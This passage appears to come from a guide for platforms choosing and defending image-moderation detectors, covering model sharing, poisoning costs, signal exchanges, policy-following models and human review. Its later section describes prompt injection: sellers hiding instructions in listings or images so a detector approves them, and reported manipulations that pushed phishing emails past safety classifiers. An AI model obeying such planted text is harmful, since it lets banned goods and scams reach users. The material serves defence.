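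| Private model trained on one platform's data | That platform's uploaders, reporters and staff | One platform | That platform's uploaders | With each retraining, but only from its own abuse | A fee per photo and its own labelling |
| Open-weight model that the platform runs | The sources of the developer's data, and uploaders if the platform trains it further | One platform for its own training, every user of the model for a flaw in the original | Anyone who downloads it | Within hours if it follows a written policy, otherwise after retraining | Hardware and staff |

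Freezing the shared model prevents uploads from changing it, but a successful evasion then works on every platform with similar thresholds until the next version is released. The marketplace can respond by changing its settings, but these are crude. Lowering its weapons threshold from 80 to 60 would block more disguised weapons, but also the kitchen knife that scored 62.

A private model limits the damage to one platform but takes fewer uploads to poison. If it trains on 100,000 of the marketplace's 3 million monthly photos, one upload in 30 enters the training data, so poisoning 1% of that data takes 30,000 uploads, compared with 1.5 million for the shared model. But uploads to the other 49 platforms don't reach the private model, and nobody else can buy access to its scores. If the provider builds it from the shared model, some of the shared model's mistakes will probably remain, and attackers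 can look for those by probing the shared model through an ordinary customer account.

The private model would also roughly double the marketplace's bill. Screening 3 million photos a month costs $3,600 at Clarifai's price, and labelling 100,000 of them would add $3,300 to $4,000 at the rates used earlier.

Running an open-weight model gives the platform more control. The platform sees the scores and the account history together, so it can notice when a seller submits variants of a photo and see how each variant changes the score. Photos don't leave its servers, and the model doesn't change until the platform changes it.

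Attackers, however, can download the same model and test photos on it without paying for queries or losing accounts. Tramèr and colleagues showed how much this helps attackers against ad blockers, which run on users' own computers. They altered ads and other web content to mislead seven visual ad detectors, and succeeded every time. A marketplace is better protected than an ad blocker because it can keep its choice of model and its thresholds secret, and can train the model further so that the public version is only an approximate copy.

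The same experiments showed that one user can harm another without poisoning the detector. The researchers placed an altered image next to someone else's harmless Facebook post, and the detector classified the harmless post as an ad. This happened because the detector examined a screenshot of the whole page, so a platform can avoid the problem by screening each upload separately.

Staff can cost much more than hardware when a platform runs its own detector. If a suitable graphics card rents for $0.50 an hour, one card costs $360 a month. At 0.2 seconds per photo, it could process the marketplace's 100,000 daily photos in under six hours, though busy periods might require a second card. Half the time of an engineer who costs $10,000 a month would add $5,000. These prices are invented, but they suggest that self-running makes most sense for a platform that already employs people who can maintain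 a model.

### The case for pooling and the case against

Suppose sellers of banned goods find a new way to disguise them and post 1,000 such photos a month, spread evenly over the 50 platforms. Each platform receives 20, and its moderators may never notice them. A provider that learns from all the platforms can use all 1,000, and if reviewers on one platform recognise the disguise, the detector's next release can protect the other 49. Small platforms benefit most, because they have the fewest examples of their own and the least money for labelling.

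The best evidence that pooling helps comes from companies that share information rather than a model. Lantern is a programme for exchanging signals about online child sexual exploitation, such as web addresses and hashes of known files. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 31 companies took part that year and shared 983,602 signals. These contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 17,778 pieces of content and 27,646 web addresses. The counts don't show how many of the accounts, pieces of content and addresses the companies would have found without Lantern, but offenders who use several services are hard for any one company to trace.

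The argument against sharing a detector is that an attacker can poison it through whichever site has the cheapest accounts. In the earlier example of a targeted attack, 450 flagged uploads used up 150 accounts. If the marketplace raises the price of an account to $20, the attack costs $3,000 there, but it costs only $15 on a forum where accounts cost 10 cents, and the shared model learns from both sites. The marketplace has then spent money on better protection and inconvenienced honest sellers without making the shared model any harder to poison.

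Mistakes in a shared system also reach many customers at once, even when nobody has attacked it. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), the notice about the February incident in its business email service, attributes the false phishing alarms to an updated rule about web addresses. The problem lasted from 5 to 12 February, partly because Microsoft had to fix a fault in the unblocking process before it could release the quarantined messages, as IBTimes UK reported in *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*. Freezing a model would not have prevented the false alarms, because the change was to a rule.

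Pooling signals can go wrong too. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that companies without enough staff may share signals or act on them without reviewing them. But BSR explains that Lantern's participants are supposed to check each signal by hand and establish a breach of their own rules before they act. A careful company can therefore reject another company's bad signal. It can't do the same with a bad training item, because the item affects the shared model's answers without appearing in anyone's review queue.

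A frozen shared model, combined with an exchange of signals, is a good default for most platforms. The provider can tell all its customers about a new disguise, and each can look for it on its own site. The provider can also collect examples for the next version and check them by hand. This arrangement adapts more slowly than monthly retraining on uploads, so a platform that faces fast-changing abuse may reasonably accept the greater poisoning risk of retraining. A private model suits a platform with unusual content and enough moderators to label it well.

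Similar exchanges exist for other kinds of abuse. Eleven companies, including Google, Meta and Amazon, have agreed to share signals about scams through a common exchange, according to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*.

### Detectors that follow a written policy

Some recent detectors need no retraining when the rules change, because they check each upload against plain-language rules that the platform sends with it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two open-weight models of this kind, which also output their reasoning. They accept only text, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). For images, the marketplace could use NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, which accepts text with a single image and supports custom policies. Another option is the model in Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral*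 (2026), which runs on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

Shieldstral answers a yes-or-no question about each item, such as "Does this image offer a weapon for sale?" The model calculates a raw value for each of the two answers and converts them into a score:

score = e^yes ÷ (e^yes + e^no)

If the raw values are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score is 0.88. The marketplace can compare this score with a threshold, as it does with an ordinary detector, and can ban a different product by changing the question.

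According to *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), a policy change in a trained image-and-text detector usually takes weeks, because the developer has to collect data, label it and retrain. The paper proposes using two models, one that describes the upload in words and one that applies the policy to the description. A rule change then requires retraining only the second model, which can save a lot of time.

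A written policy still needs testing. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that instructions don't guarantee how a language model will behave, and that how quickly a platform can adapt depends on writing and evaluating them. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words, and notes that accuracy falls slightly with each policy added to the same request.

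These detectors also don't replace trained classifiers. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than these detectors, and it uses small, fast classifiers to select what its slower policy model examines. In some recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. The policy model can only catch what the first classifier forwards. If the classifier forwards 98% of prohibited items and the policy model recognises 90% of those, the platform catches about 88%.

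Uploads don't change a self-run detector, which is its main advantage against poisoning, though the developer's own training data may still contain poison. Platforms can also share rules without sharing uploads. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), for instance, OpenAI released a set of ready-made policies that any platform can use.

But user feedback can still influence a detector through the examples it is given. OpenAI's guide recommends including four to six short examples in a policy. If the marketplace takes one from an appeal that a moderator wrongly accepted, the mistake makes up at least a sixth of the examples and takes effect immediately. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that adapts through a library of past cases instead of retraining. Anyone who can get a wrong case into such a library may influence later decisions on similar content.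 If someone finds the case, removing it is much easier than removing its effect from a trained model.

### Instructions hidden in an upload

A detector that follows written instructions may also follow instructions in the content it assesses, which is called prompt injection. For example, a seller could add text to a listing that instructs the detector to approve it. This is a form of evasion because it affects one decision and leaves the detector unchanged.

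Images can carry such text too. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, reviews experiments in which misleading words in a picture overrode what the picture showed, and others in which they redirected the model as an instruction would. Having a model describe the image in words first doesn't necessarily solve this, because the description may repeat the text.

Attackers have started using prompt injection against AI detectors. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page that advertised supposed military glasses and contained hidden instructions for an AI system that reviews ads. The team knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad checker in use. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing* reports that the injections the company most often finds in email try to confuse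 automated analysis. Sublime sells email protection, which gives it good data but also a commercial interest in emphasizing the threat.

How well a detector resists manipulation depends heavily on the task. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the same manipulated texts to eight systems, including general language models and classifiers built for safety. One group of manipulations got no harmful requests past Jev, a commercial detector that answers preset questions with probabilities. Of the phishing emails that Jev had flagged, the same group got 19% to 29% past it. The researchers suggest that Jev resists better when there is a clear rule to check than when it has to weigh several clues.

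Models trained specifically for safety could also be manipulated. One manipulation made Meta's Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged, yet it made another Meta classifier more likely to flag emails. The tests used only text, with 100 cases per condition, so the exact rates are weak evidence about photos. But the results show why a platform should test a detector on the kind of content its users upload before relying on it.

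The marketplace can limit the risk by running an ordinary image classifier alongside the policy model and sending a listing to a reviewer if either flags it. The ordinary classifier doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker has to find a separate way past it. Text addressed to the screening system is also a good reason for review, since an honest seller has no reason to include it.

### Dividing the work

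Only the provider can compare traffic across platforms, vet customers, trace the data its model learned from, and withdraw a faulty version for everyone. A platform can ask for these measures.

The platform controls accounts and block notices, and only it can decide which errors matter most for its users. It also knows how appeals end and which accounts it later closes for fraud. The provider needs some of this information to judge its training data, but gets it only if the platform sends it.

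A platform that runs its own detector must also do its own testing and record-keeping. It can't see what the vendor of a shared detector can see across 50 platforms, so it should join a signal-sharing exchange if one covers its kind of abuse.

The contract should divide the remaining responsibilities clearly. The periods below are suggestions.

| Subject | What to agree |
|---|---|
| Training use | Whether the provider may keep uploads, corrections and appeal results, which models it may train on them, and what it does with them when the customer leaves |
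| Model changes | 30 days' notice of a new version, time to test it while the old one stays available, and immediate notice of urgent changes, including changes to rules or thresholds |
| Incidents | A report within two working days that names the affected versions, dates and classes, help with reversing wrong decisions, and a duty on the platform to report suspected attacks |
| Uploader identifiers | How the platform creates the codes, how often they change, how long the provider keeps them, and when it may ask the platform to investigate an account |

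The clause on training use should name corrections and appeals, because a provider may treat them differently from ordinary traffic, as Microsoft does with Sample Content. The clause on model changes should also cover changes to rules, as the February email incident showed.

A small platform usually has to accept a provider's standard terms, but it can look for a provider that doesn't train on uploads by default and lets customers choose when to change versions.

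### When a person should decide

Neumann and colleagues argue that language models can't take responsibility for moderation decisions and should therefore only assist people. Having people decide on every upload would be impractical. At 30 seconds per photo, reviewing the marketplace's 100,000 daily photos would take 833 hours, or about 104 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The platform therefore has to reserve human review for decisions where an error would do the most harm.

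A simple calculation helps to choose these decisions. Let p be the probability that an upload is prohibited. Allowing it has an expected cost of p times the harm of a missed violation, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the harm of a wrongful block. If a reviewer nearly always decides correctly, review is worthwhile when it costs less than both, which is when

review cost ÷ harm of a miss < p < 1 − review cost ÷ harm of a wrongful block

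With an invented cost of $0.50 per review, the results might look like this:

| Decision | Harm of a miss | Harm of a wrongful block | Review when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an off-topic photo | $1 | $1 | Never |
| Block a knife listing | $20 | $5 | 2.5% and 90% |
| Block a suspected firearm listing | $1,000 | $5 | 0.05% and 90% |
| Close a seller's account | $50 | $500 | 1% and 99.9% |

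A person should nearly always be involved in closing an account, while software can handle off-topic photos alone. If a miss would be very harmful, the marketplace should hide the listing until the reviewer has looked at it. Monetary estimates of harm are rough, and some harms can't sensibly be priced, but even rough figures are better than one threshold for everything.

The calculation needs probabilities, and a score of 62 doesn't necessarily mean a 62% chance that a photo is prohibited. The marketplace can check this by counting how many past photos with scores around 62 turned out to be prohibited. Attackers make the method less reliable still, because they work to get low scores for prohibited photos, so a platform should also review a random sample of low-scoring photos and sample more heavily from new accounts.

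Low confidence can be a useful warning. In one test by Li, Huang and colleagues, a manipulation got 7 of 79 flagged requests past Jev. Jev's confidence was low for all seven, so sending uncertain cases to a person would have caught them. Seven cases are too few to show that this will usually happen.

Attackers can also try to overload the reviewers. Suppose the marketplace's staff can review 500 photos a day and normally receive 400. An attacker who spends $200 to post 2,000 harmless but ambiguous photos from 100 accounts creates a backlog that takes 20 days to clear. The marketplace can limit how many photos each new account can have in the queue and review the most harmful categories first. It also needs a rule for overdue photos that lets a photo of a teapot go live but keeps a suspected firearm hidden.
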